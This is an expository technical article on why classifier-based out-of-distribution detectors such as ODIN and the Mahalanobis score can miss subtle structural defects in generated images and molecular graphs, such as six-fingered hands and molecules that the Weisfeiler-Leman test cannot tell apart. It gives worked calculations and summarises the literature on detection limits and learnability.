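# Why ODIN, Mahalanobis and similar detectors can miss subtle corruptions in generated images and graphs

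## How ODIN and Mahalanobis scores work, and what a subtle corruption is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an object comes from a different distribution than a set of reference data. The usual method passes the object through a neural network that already sorts objects into classes, then condenses the network's internal numbers into a single score of normality. ODIN (from "Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks") and the Mahalanobis score, which appeared in 2017 and 2018, are two of the best-known scores of this type. Both were designed to protect classifiers from photographs of unfamiliar things. Generators of images, graphs and molecules raise a different problem. They produce structured outputs, which are correct only if their parts fit together, and such an output can be of the expected kind and still break a rule of that kind.

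A hand with six fingers is a familiar example of a subtle corruption. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model (a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step) on 5,000 good images of hands, and it produced some hands with extra or missing fingers. Suppose a classifier that separates hands from feet and faces receives one of these images. The skin, nails, knuckles and palm are all present and the label "hand" is correct, so the classifier's confidence may well be 99.6%, compared with 99.7% for a normal hand. A detector that uses only this confidence can barely distinguish the two.

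The picture is still out of distribution in the strict sense. Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample that has zero or vanishingly small probability under the real data distribution, and a six-fingered hand meets that definition if every training hand has five fingers. The detectors can miss it because their scores don't measure that probability.

Much larger networks also have trouble counting fingers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remark in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* that GPT-4o still struggled to count the fingers in a clear picture of a hand. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, includes a matched pair of pictures that differ by one extra finger. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) list a "six finger hallucination" among the behaviours whose internal computation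 they traced in Google's Gemma-3-4B. These papers don't test OOD detectors, but they do suggest that recognising a hand is a separate skill from checking that it has the right number of fingers.

### Logits, features and two measures of success

A classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives K positive numbers that add up to 1, so they look like probabilities.

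The network's features are the numbers in its intermediate layers. Most detectors use the layer just before the logits. In an image network, an earlier layer typically holds many channels, each a grid with one value per position in the picture. Pooling combines the values from all positions into one vector for the whole image, for instance by averaging each channel. Pooling therefore discards where each value occurred.

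A classifier-based score is any detection score computed from these logits or features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods into logit-based and feature-based families. It also points out that the logits are a function of the last features, so a defect that doesn't change those features doesn't change the logits either.

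Two numbers measure how well a score separates normal from abnormal items. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal item as more abnormal than a random normal one. Perfect separation gives 100% and random ranking gives 50%. The FPR95 is the share of abnormal items that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of normal items. A "false positive" here is an abnormal item that the detector accepts as normal. For example, with 1,000 normal hands and 1,000 six-fingered ones, the threshold accepts 950 of the normal hands. If it also accepts 900 of the six-fingered hands, the FPR95 is 90%. Lower values are better, and random ranking gives 95%.

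### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the K softmax values. For logits z₁, …, z_K:

MSP(x) = max over k of exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

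Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that softmax values are poor measures of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%, so the ranking can be useful even when the absolute values are meaningless. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks) reached an AUROC of 95% at telling those photographs from photographs of scenes. The weakest result was for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, which had an AUROC of 61% at flagging words from blogs. Its average confidence on the blogs was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the blog examples are unusually close to the training data.

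### ODIN

In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) kept the softmax and made two changes to its computation, neither of which requires retraining the classifier.

The first is temperature scaling. Before applying the softmax, ODIN divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

S_k(x; T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

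At T = 1, the largest value of S is the MSP. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found that detection improved as T rose, with little further gain above about 100.

A short calculation shows what a large temperature does. When T is much larger than the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. Write z_top for the largest logit and z̄ for the mean of all K logits. The numerator for the top class becomes 1 + z_top/T, and the denominator becomes K + K·z̄/T, or K(1 + z̄/T). Dividing, and dropping terms of order 1/T², leaves

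S_top ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (z_top − z̄)/T)

K and T are the same for every image, so only z_top − z̄, the gap between the top logit and the average logit, varies. At high temperature, ODIN therefore ranks images mainly by that gap. Liang and colleagues reach the same conclusion using U₁, the average difference between the top logit and each of the others, which equals the gap times K/(K − 1).

Invented numbers make this concrete. Let the three classes be hand, foot and face. A normal hand gives logits of (10, 4, 1), and a six-fingered hand gives (9.8, 4.1, 1.2). Leaving out ODIN's change to the input, the scores are:

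| | Normal hand | Six-fingered hand |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (10, 4, 1) | (9.8, 4.1, 1.2) |
| Top softmax value at T = 1 (MSP) | 0.9974 | 0.9965 |
| Top logit minus mean logit | 5.00 | 4.77 |
| Top softmax value at T = 1,000 | 0.33500 | 0.33492 |

The scores at T = 1,000 are almost identical because every image scores near one third, but this is harmless in itself because only their order counts. Whether the six-fingered hand can be detected depends on how its gap of 4.77 compares with the gaps for ordinary hands. If those range from 3 to 8 as lighting and pose vary, 4.77 is well inside the range and no threshold will isolate the defective hand. If they all fell between 4.95 and 5.05, the same logits would clearly reveal the defect.

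Changing the temperature can also reverse how two images rank. An image with logits (10, 5, −3) has an MSP of 0.9933, below both hands in the table, but its gap is 6, above both. Liang and colleagues use such patterns to explain why a high T helps. For a dog in CIFAR-10, the "cat" logit is close to the top logit and the "truck" logit is far below it, whereas their example of a foreign image has one high logit and the rest bunched together. At moderate temperatures, a second term, the average squared distance from the top logit, lowers the scores of familiar images, but its weight shrinks as T grows.

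ODIN's other change is to the input. The steps are:

1. Run the image through the network and note the top class.
2. Compute, for each pixel, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the logarithm of the top softmax value. This is the sign of the gradient.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the score.
4. Run the altered image through the network, take its top softmax value at temperature T and compare it with a threshold.

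The altered image is x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_top(x; T)). The shift raises the log score by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so their scores rise more, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The step uses the same mathematics as an adversarial attack (a small deliberate change that makes a network misclassify), but with the opposite aim. In one of their main experiments, ε was 0.0012.

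At high temperature T, log S_top is roughly a constant plus the gap divided by T, so the method with both changes ranks images by the gap plus ε times how steeply the gap changes with the pixels. A defective image can pass if its gap and that steepness both resemble those of normal images.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines an energy score, E(x) = −T · log Σ_j exp(z_j/T), which also uses only the logits. More familiar images have lower energy. Unlike the softmax, the score changes when all logits rise or fall together. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave confidences of 1.00 to a familiar image and 0.99 to an unfamiliar one, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

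### The Mahalanobis score

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used features instead of logits. They reasoned that softmax outputs fit the labels too closely, so an image far from all the training data can still fall well inside one class's region. They modeled each class's features as a normal (Gaussian) distribution and measured how far a new image's features were from the nearest class.

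Write f(x) for the feature vector of image x. From the training images one computes, for each class c, the average feature vector μ_c. Then one subtracts from each training image's features its own class average and computes a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together. The matrix records how much the features vary in each direction and how they vary jointly, and all classes share it. The score is

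M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Because of the minus sign, a high score means the image is close to some class. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales distance by the usual spread of the features. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 0.25, an image 3 units from the class average along the first gets a penalty of 3²/9 = 1, while the same distance along the second gives a penalty of 3²/0.25 = 36. A defect therefore affects the score strongly if it moves the features in a direction where normal objects hardly vary, but very little if it moves them in a direction where pose or lighting already makes them vary.

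Lee and colleagues added an input change like ODIN's, using the Mahalanobis score in place of the softmax. They also computed the score at several layers of the network. Average pooling reduces each channel to one number, and each layer ℓ has its own means and covariance. The final score is a weighted sum Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), and a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, sets the weights α_ℓ. In its standard form, this regression is trained on both normal and abnormal images, so the complete detector is fitted using samples of what it must detect.

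"The Mahalanobis score" can therefore refer to several different scores. To avoid training on abnormal samples, *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tests three versions: one on the first block of layers, one on the last layer, and one that averages all layers with equal weight. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaces the class-by-class score with a "marginal" one and finds that it detects foreign images as well as the original does. It argues that the Mahalanobis score works because it does not depend on the classifier's confidence in its prediction. ODIN does depend on that confidence, and the same paper improves detection by combining the two scores.

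### The results that made the methods popular

The headline figure for ODIN came from a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the reference data and crops from Tiny-ImageNet (small images from 200 classes) as the abnormal ones. The FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. In some of Liang and colleagues' other pairings, ODIN still let through a much larger share of the abnormal images:

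| Classifier and reference data | Abnormal images | FPR95 with MSP | FPR95 with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to subtle defects. The familiar and unfamiliar images there both come from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, and have the same size and style. ODIN has almost no advantage, and both figures are not far from the 95% that a random ranking would give. Liang and colleagues expected this and called detection in this setting "extremely hard".

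Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector then outperformed ODIN. With a ResNet (another common classifier) trained on CIFAR-100, and indoor and outdoor scenes from the LSUN dataset as the abnormal images, it caught 90.9% of the scenes at the 95% threshold, compared with ODIN's 45.6%. They also tested the parts of their method separately, using CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of house numbers as the abnormal images. The Mahalanobis score on the last features alone caught 54.5% of the house numbers, more than MSP's 32.5% but well below ODIN's 86.6%. Adding the input change raised this to 92.3%, adding the other layers instead raised it to 91.5%, and adding both raised it to 96.4%.

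Tuning also affected the results. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images held out from each abnormal dataset, though they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal images, then repeated the tuning with adversarial images as the only abnormal examples. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10 against LSUN, the share of abnormal images caught fell only from 98.9% to 98.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the reference and house numbers as the abnormal images, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

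Nearly all these tests compare one whole dataset with another, such as images of animals and vehicles with images of rooms, house numbers or pure noise. The images differ in subject, and often in cropping, resizing and texture too. Liang and colleagues think their cropped images stand out from CIFAR-100 because a crop contains only local context. Lee and colleagues found that early layers, which respond to low-level detail, often separated Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN from CIFAR-10 better than the final features did. Some of the detectors' success probably comes from these surface differences, which are far fewer in images from a good generator of hands.

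### Degradation, novel class and semantic corruption

The word "abnormal" covers things that have little in common. Degradation is damage to the image as a whole, such as noise, blur or weather effects. Many papers call this "corruption". Guille-Escuret and colleagues, for example, use the word in their benchmark for defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness changes, all at maximum strength. A blurred image of a hand still shows a hand, but its local detail is visibly wrong nearly everywhere.

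A novel class is a kind of object that the classifier never saw in training, such as an aeroplane for a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Any label the classifier can give such an object is wrong. Most OOD research concerns this case.

A semantic corruption is a defect that breaks a rule for that kind of object even though the local details look normal. Examples include the six-fingered hand and a molecule in which every atom has a permissible number of bonds but the bonds form the wrong rings. Such a defect is a structural hallucination when a generative model produces it unprompted. Extra fingers are the best-known type. *RODS* (2025), a study of diffusion sampling, classifies other hand defects, including missing fingers, abnormal palms, and hands with the correct number of fingers in an anatomically implausible arrangement.

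The standard terms for distribution shift don't fit this kind of corruption well. Li and colleagues, following common usage, divide shifts into covariate shifts, which leave the correct label unchanged, and semantic shifts, which introduce new classes. A good result on semantic shift is therefore not direct evidence that a detector can catch semantic corruption. A six-fingered hand keeps its label, so it would count as a covariate shift, but it has none of the noise or style changes that people usually test as covariate shifts.

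Fu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that degradation and semantic corruption are separate quantities. They trained a diffusion model on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. One network then set aside generated images too blurred or deformed for counting, and a second counted the fingers in the rest. With one common sampling method, raising the number of denoising steps from 25 to 100 reduced the share of blurred or deformed images from 18.1% to 10.6%, but increased the share of hands with a wrong finger count from 13.0% to 14.6%. A much slower method with 1,000 steps lowered both shares, to 2.4% and 10.8%, so reducing one does not always increase the other.

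The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Fu and colleagues group severely deformed fingers with blurred images, although a finger bent the wrong way arguably violates the anatomy of a hand just as a sixth finger does. Their choice is practical, because nobody can count the fingers on a badly deformed hand.

### Why a generated object needs a second network

ODIN needs logits, and the standard Mahalanobis score needs features from a network trained to classify. A generator usually provides neither. The diffusion model in Aithal and colleagues' experiments takes a noisy image and a time step and predicts the noise to remove, so its output is an array in the shape of the image and contains no class scores. A graph generator likewise produces nodes and connections without classifying the graph.

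Scoring a generated object therefore requires running the finished object through a separate classifier. For an image, this might be a DenseNet or a ResNet. For a graph, it is often a message-passing network, in which each node repeatedly combines its features with those of its neighbours before pooling merges all nodes into one vector. The score reflects what the classifier learned for its own task. A classifier of hands, feet and faces can reach perfect accuracy without counting anything, so its training does not favour features that preserve the finger count.

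Fu and colleagues also needed separate networks, but they trained them to detect the defect itself. Their quality filter learned from 2,500 generated images labeled by people, and their finger counter from 2,000 images with marked fingertips. Three people checked both networks on 500 images and found that the filter was right more than 96% of the time and the counter more than 99%. The images therefore contained enough information for a network with the right training to detect the defect.

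Using the second network also requires choosing the reference data. If the reference set consists of photographs, a detector may flag generated hands just because they are generated. Guille-Escuret and colleagues treat synthetic images as a separate type of shift. Such a detector could separate photographs from generated images well and still be no better than chance at telling generated hands with five fingers from those with six. A test for subtle corruption therefore needs to compare sound and defective outputs of the same generator.

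## What theory says a score from logits or features can and cannot detect

When a fixed classifier scores images of five-fingered and six-fingered hands from the same generator, some limits on how well the score can separate them follow from the structure of the score alone, while others depend on what the classifier learned. For graphs, a standard network provably cannot distinguish some defective graphs from valid ones.

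### Equal features give equal scores

A score that uses only the features f(x) of an object x has the form s(f(x)). If images of a normal hand x and a six-fingered hand x′ satisfy f(x) = f(x′), then s(f(x)) = s(f(x′)) for every possible s. This applies to the Mahalanobis distance, and also to the energy and the MSP, because logits are computed from the features. Two images with different features can still have equal logits, so a feature-based score can separate some pairs that no logit-based score can.

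Exact equality is rare for images, so it helps to restate the argument for whole distributions. Let P be the distribution of sound hands and Q the distribution of corrupted ones, and let P_f and Q_f be the distributions of their features. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set A of feature vectors. Its detection rate is Q_f(A) and its false alarm rate is P_f(A). The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set, so

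Q_f(A) − P_f(A) ≤ TV(P_f, Q_f) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The right-hand inequality holds because every set of feature vectors corresponds to a set of images, but many sets of images don't correspond to any set of feature vectors.

If sound hands always have five fingers and corrupted ones always have six, TV(P, Q) is 1, and some rule applied to the pixels separates them perfectly. Suppose the TV distance t between their features is only 0.10. A detector using those features can have a detection rate at most t above its false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it can therefore flag no more than 15% of the six-fingered hands, and its FPR95 is at least 85%. The same bound limits the AUROC to 1/2 + t − t²/2, or 59.5%. Training on thousands of labeled defects would not improve these limits unless it also changed the features.

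Nobody knows the TV distance for a real network, and it is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. As a substitute, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, on the features of both normal and abnormal images. They treated the gap between its AUROC and 100% as an error that no feature-based method can avoid. That doesn't follow, because a curved boundary can separate features that no flat boundary can. The gap only estimates how much information the features are missing.

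### Gradients and early layers

The argument applies only partly to ODIN, because ODIN changes the pixels according to a gradient, which is not a function of the features or the logits. Suppose a toy classifier takes images with two pixels, and the gap between its top logit and its average logit is the product of the pixel values. The images (1, 4) and (2, 2) both have a gap of 4, but their gradients are (4, 1) and (2, 2). With ε = 0.01, ODIN raises both pixels of each image by 0.01. The gaps become 4.0501 and 4.0401, so the scores differ.

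The equal-features argument applies to ODIN only when it uses the features of the image after ODIN has altered it. The same is true of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which also alters its input. This exception does not guarantee better detection. Liang and colleagues observed larger total gradients for familiar photographs than for unfamiliar ones, but nothing in the mathematics requires images of five-fingered hands to have larger gradients than images of six-fingered ones.

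Another exception is a detector that draws on several layers, which can use information that the last layer has lost, provided the pooling at each layer doesn't remove it first. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define a layer's pre-image as the set of all inputs that produce the same activations there. Two inputs that agree at an early layer also agree at every later one, so these sets never shrink with depth and the TV distance never grows.

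### Information that is present but underweighted

A detector can also fail even when the features contain enough information to tell normal objects from abnormal ones. Li and colleagues separate "indistinguishable" features, where normal and abnormal objects overlap, from "irrelevant" ones, which add noise to the distance and hide the few directions in which the two differ.

An idealised case shows how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer. Suppose that, after rescaling by Σ⁻¹, the features of normal hands are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of 2,048 squared variables, each with mean 1 and variance 2. This sum has mean 2,048 and variance 4,096, so its standard deviation is 64.

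Now let a sixth finger shift the features by 3 standard deviations along one direction. That is a big change in that direction, but it adds only 3² = 9 to the average squared distance. The variance rises slightly, to 4,132. For two roughly Gaussian scores, the AUROC is Φ(difference in means / √(sum of variances)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(4,096 + 4,132)) = Φ(0.099) ≈ 54%

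A detector that measured only the affected direction, and flagged high values, would reach an AUROC of 98%. Its FPR95 would be about 9%, compared with about 93% for the Mahalanobis distance. The size of the shift is the same in every row below, and only the number of features changes:

| Number of features in the distance | AUROC for a shift of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 32 | 76% |
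| 128 | 65% |
| 512 | 58% |
| 2,048 | 54% |

Here the TV distance between the two feature distributions is 0.87, so the features clearly contain information that distinguishes them. But the Mahalanobis distance gives equal weight to all 2,048 rescaled directions, 2,047 of which contribute only noise.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shift. A shift of 11 standard deviations along one direction would give about 90%, and a shift of 1 standard deviation along each of 100 directions would give about 86%. The calculation also assumes Gaussian features, which real features are not. Dilution is therefore a reason to expect weak detection of small, concentrated changes, but it doesn't prove that a detector will miss them. Keeping only the useful directions would reduce dilution, but finding them requires examples of the abnormal objects, and Li and colleagues found that the best directions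 for one abnormal dataset worsened detection of others.

### Why a classifier may discard the defect

Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, rewards a classifier for giving the correct label a high probability. Training a classifier this way to recognize hands, feet and faces doesn't encourage it to preserve the finger count, or particularly to discard it, so some trace of the count may survive as a by-product of other features.

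Jacobsen and colleagues showed how much of an image a successful classifier can leave out of its logits. They trained an invertible network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network turns each image into a list of numbers as long as the image's own, and the image can be recomputed exactly from that list. The classifier uses 1,000 of these numbers as its logits and ignores the rest, which they call nuisance variables. They then combined the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first.

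The network's top choice was wrong on 29.5% of the validation images, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50, so it was not an unusually poor classifier. A gradient search produced similar pairs for a ResNet-152, which isn't invertible, although the logits matched only approximately. A shortage of training data was not the cause either. In an artificial task where the two classes were spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, the network classified everything correctly, but Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction.

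Their explanation uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing b reduces the uncertainty about a. Write y for the label, z_s for the logits and z_n for the nuisance variables. Because the network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Cross-entropy training raises the first term on the right. The second term is the information about the label that remains in the nuisance variables z_n once the logits are known, and a classifier can reach high accuracy without bringing it to zero. Jacobsen and colleagues propose training an extra classifier to predict the label from z_n, and penalising the main network whenever it succeeds. This moves label-related information into the logits. It would not help detect the six-fingered hand, because the label is "hand" whether there are five fingers or six, so the finger count contains no information about the label.

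These experiments apply most directly to MSP, energy and other scores that use only the logits. A Mahalanobis score on the invertible network's complete output could still respond to the change, since that output retains all the information in the image. The constructed pairs show that very different images can have the same logits, but not whether the mistakes of a hand generator also leave the logits unchanged.

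Training a classifier to resist tiny adversarial changes can also make it ignore small changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true label but not the prediction.

### What pooling removes from an image

Average pooling discards positions but can still reveal a sixth finger. Suppose one channel has the value 1 at each fingertip and 0 elsewhere on a 7 by 7 grid. Its mean is 5/49, or 0.102, for a normal hand and 6/49, or 0.122, for a hand with six fingers. However, curled or hidden fingers may make the mean vary by more than 1/49 among normal hands. Maximum pooling would give 1 for both hands. For this channel, either type of pooling gives the same value for a normal hand and one whose five fingers are in the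 wrong order.

Whether this argument holds depends on the size of the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one value in the grid. Suppose a clock face has no rim, just twelve numerals on plain white, and the 3 and 9 are swapped. If each receptive field can cover one numeral but is too small to reach a second, the faulty clock contains the same local views as the correct one, at different positions. The channel means are then equal, apart from small differences caused by how the grid lines up with the numerals. The argument fails once a receptive field covers three neighbouring numerals, because the faulty clock then produces a view of 2, 9 and 4 that no correct clock contains.

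In deep networks, receptive fields in the last layer can cover the entire image, so the final pooled features may well encode how its parts are arranged, though this is not guaranteed. Pooling is more likely to discard arrangement in early layers, where receptive fields are small. This is a problem for a Mahalanobis detector that combines layers, because the early layers hold the most information about the image before pooling but little more than averages of local detail afterward. In a semantic corruption, that local detail looks normal by definition.

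### Graphs with identical features

With graphs, one can go from "may" to "must". Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, writes a message-passing network in three equations. Each node v starts with an input vector h_v⁽⁰⁾, and layer k computes

a_v⁽ᵏ⁾ = aggregate{ h_u⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ for all neighbours u of v }

h_v⁽ᵏ⁾ = update( h_v⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, a_v⁽ᵏ⁾ )

After the last layer L, a readout function pools all the nodes into one vector for the graph:

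h_G = readout{ h_v⁽ᴸ⁾ for all nodes v }

The braces stand for multisets, collections in which repeats count but order doesn't. This structure closely matches a much older procedure, the Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) colouring test of 1968, which checks whether two graphs could be the same graph drawn differently:

1. Give every node a colour based on its own label, or one common colour if there are no labels.
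2. Give each node a new colour determined by its current colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
3. Compare how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have. If the counts differ, the graphs are different.
4. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 until the colouring stops splitting nodes into finer groups. If the counts still match, the graphs are only "possibly" the same.

Colour refinement cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes, each with two neighbours. All nodes start with the same colour, so every node has two neighbours of that colour and receives the same new colour. The same happens in every later round, so the colour counts of the two graphs always match. A graph neural network can have the same problem. If every node starts at 1 and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own, every node has the value 3 after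 one layer and 9 after two. The values then sum to 54 for both graphs.

Sato points out that the same thing happens with any two graphs of equal size in which every node has the same label and the same number of neighbours. Decaprismane and dodecahedrane are a chemical example. Both molecules have 20 carbon atoms, each bonded to three other carbons.

The test also fails on less regular molecules. Decalin has two six-atom rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-atom rings with a bond between them. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈, with ten carbons and eleven bonds between carbons. The first round of colouring separates the two carbons that have three carbon neighbours (call them junctions) from the eight that have two. The next round splits those eight into carbons that touch a junction ("near") and carbons that don't ("far"). After that the colouring is stable:

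| Colour | Neighbours of each such carbon | Number in decalin | Number in bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | one junction, two near | 2 | 2 |
| Near | one junction, one far | 4 | 4 |
| Far | one near, one far | 4 | 4 |

Adding the hydrogens doesn't help, since each junction carbon has one and every other carbon has two, in both molecules.

If nodes of the same colour, in either graph, have equal vectors at some layer, they also receive equal multisets of vectors from their neighbours, so the aggregate and update functions give them equal vectors at the next layer. Since the vectors start out equal, they stay equal after any number of layers, as *On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also explains. The readout therefore receives the same multiset from both graphs and returns the same vector for each. This holds for every parameter setting, so more training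 cannot change it. Attention restricted to neighbours doesn't change it either. *MIPS* (2025), a paper on predicting polymer properties, proves that message passing and localized attention both give identical outputs for certain pairs of different polymer graphs.

Neither exception for images helps here. The node vectors match at every layer, so a Mahalanobis score that combines layers is the same for both molecules. The gradient for an atom's input also depends only on the atom's colour, because the backward computation runs over the same neighbourhoods. ODIN's input change would therefore alter matching atoms equally, and the two molecules would still get the same score.

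Identical colour counts hide a defective graph only if it shares them with a normal graph. If the reference molecules include decalin and a generator produces bicyclopentyl instead of decalin's two fused six-atom rings, the faulty molecule gets the same score as decalin. If no reference molecule has the same colour counts, the faulty molecule's score may still be unusual. Many errors also change the counts, for example by giving an atom one bond too many.

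The WL test can also overestimate which graphs a network can distinguish. The test always gives different multisets different colours, whereas a mean gives the same result for {1, 2} and {1, 1, 2, 2}. A network that averages over all nodes in its readout cannot distinguish a ring of five identical atoms from a ring of six, though it can if it sums over them instead.

Several additions do break the ties:

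- **Ring sizes.** If each atom's input records the smallest ring it belongs to, decalin's atoms start with 6 and bicyclopentyl's with 5, so the first colouring already differs.
- **Positional encodings.** These give each node numbers computed from the whole graph, often from its Laplacian, a matrix that describes the connections. *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer* (2022) uses such an encoding to separate two rings with different patterns of extra links, which plain message passing cannot do.
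- **Spectral scaling.** ChebNet, a network that works with the Laplacian, divides by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives this value as 2.0 for decalin and 1.8418 for bicyclopentyl. It equals 2 only for graphs with no odd-length rings, so it would not separate two molecules whose rings are all even. An implementation that fixes the constant at 2 to save time loses the difference altogether.
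- **Path counts.** *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) counts the shortest paths that run through each bond. In bicyclopentyl all 25 paths between the two rings cross a single bond, and decalin has no such bridge.
- **Larger groups of nodes.** The three-dimensional WL test colours triples of nodes. It can detect that two triangles are disconnected, but a molecule with 50 atoms has 125,000 ordered triples.

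With each of these, a proof that the detector must fail no longer applies, but the detector may still not work. The new difference can be small relative to the variation among normal molecules, in which case the dilution calculation also applies to the graph's features.

### What learnability theory adds

Everything so far took the classifier's features as given. Theorists have also studied the broader question of whether any algorithm could learn to detect abnormal objects from normal samples alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) posed this question in the framework of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to the AUROC.

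The theory covers a family of situations, each with its own normal and abnormal distribution. Detection is learnable for the family if one algorithm, given only normal samples, approaches the best error its class of rules allows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family. No algorithm can do this if normal and abnormal objects can overlap without restriction. The right decision for an object that occurs in both distributions depends on how often it is abnormal, which can't be estimated from normal samples alone.

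Even when the two distributions don't overlap, the training samples may not determine which one a new image belongs to. For example, a new hand that differs a little from every training image could be normal in one case and abnormal in another. The training samples can be the same in both cases, so a rule that classifies the hand correctly in one will misclassify it in the other.

Fang and colleagues prove a precise version of this for fully connected networks with MSP, temperature-scaled softmax or energy scores. When all separated pairs of distributions are possible, some such network makes detection learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32 × 32 colour images with 256 levels per channel, so learnability in this sense gives no guarantee at any achievable sample size.

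The theorem also matches ODIN in practice less closely than its formulas suggest. It omits ODIN's change to the input, and it lets the learning algorithm choose the network's weights for detection, whereas ODIN uses the weights of a trained classifier. The three scores it covers don't include Mahalanobis. The theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every separated pair, but it doesn't establish whether a particular ResNet misses a corruption such as a sixth finger.

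Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried to explain why detectors work better in practice than these results suggest. They relaxed the definition so that the number of samples may depend on the distribution in question. Even then, separation alone was insufficient, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Additional assumptions changed the answer:

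| Assumption, in addition to separate normal and abnormal regions | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distribution | Learnable with one sample size for the whole family |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The regions are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal regions have limited diameter |
| The normal or the abnormal data have a density without abrupt jumps (Hölder-continuous) | Yes | Yes, if the normal regions have limited diameter |
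| The normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex and the normal data have a density | Yes | No |

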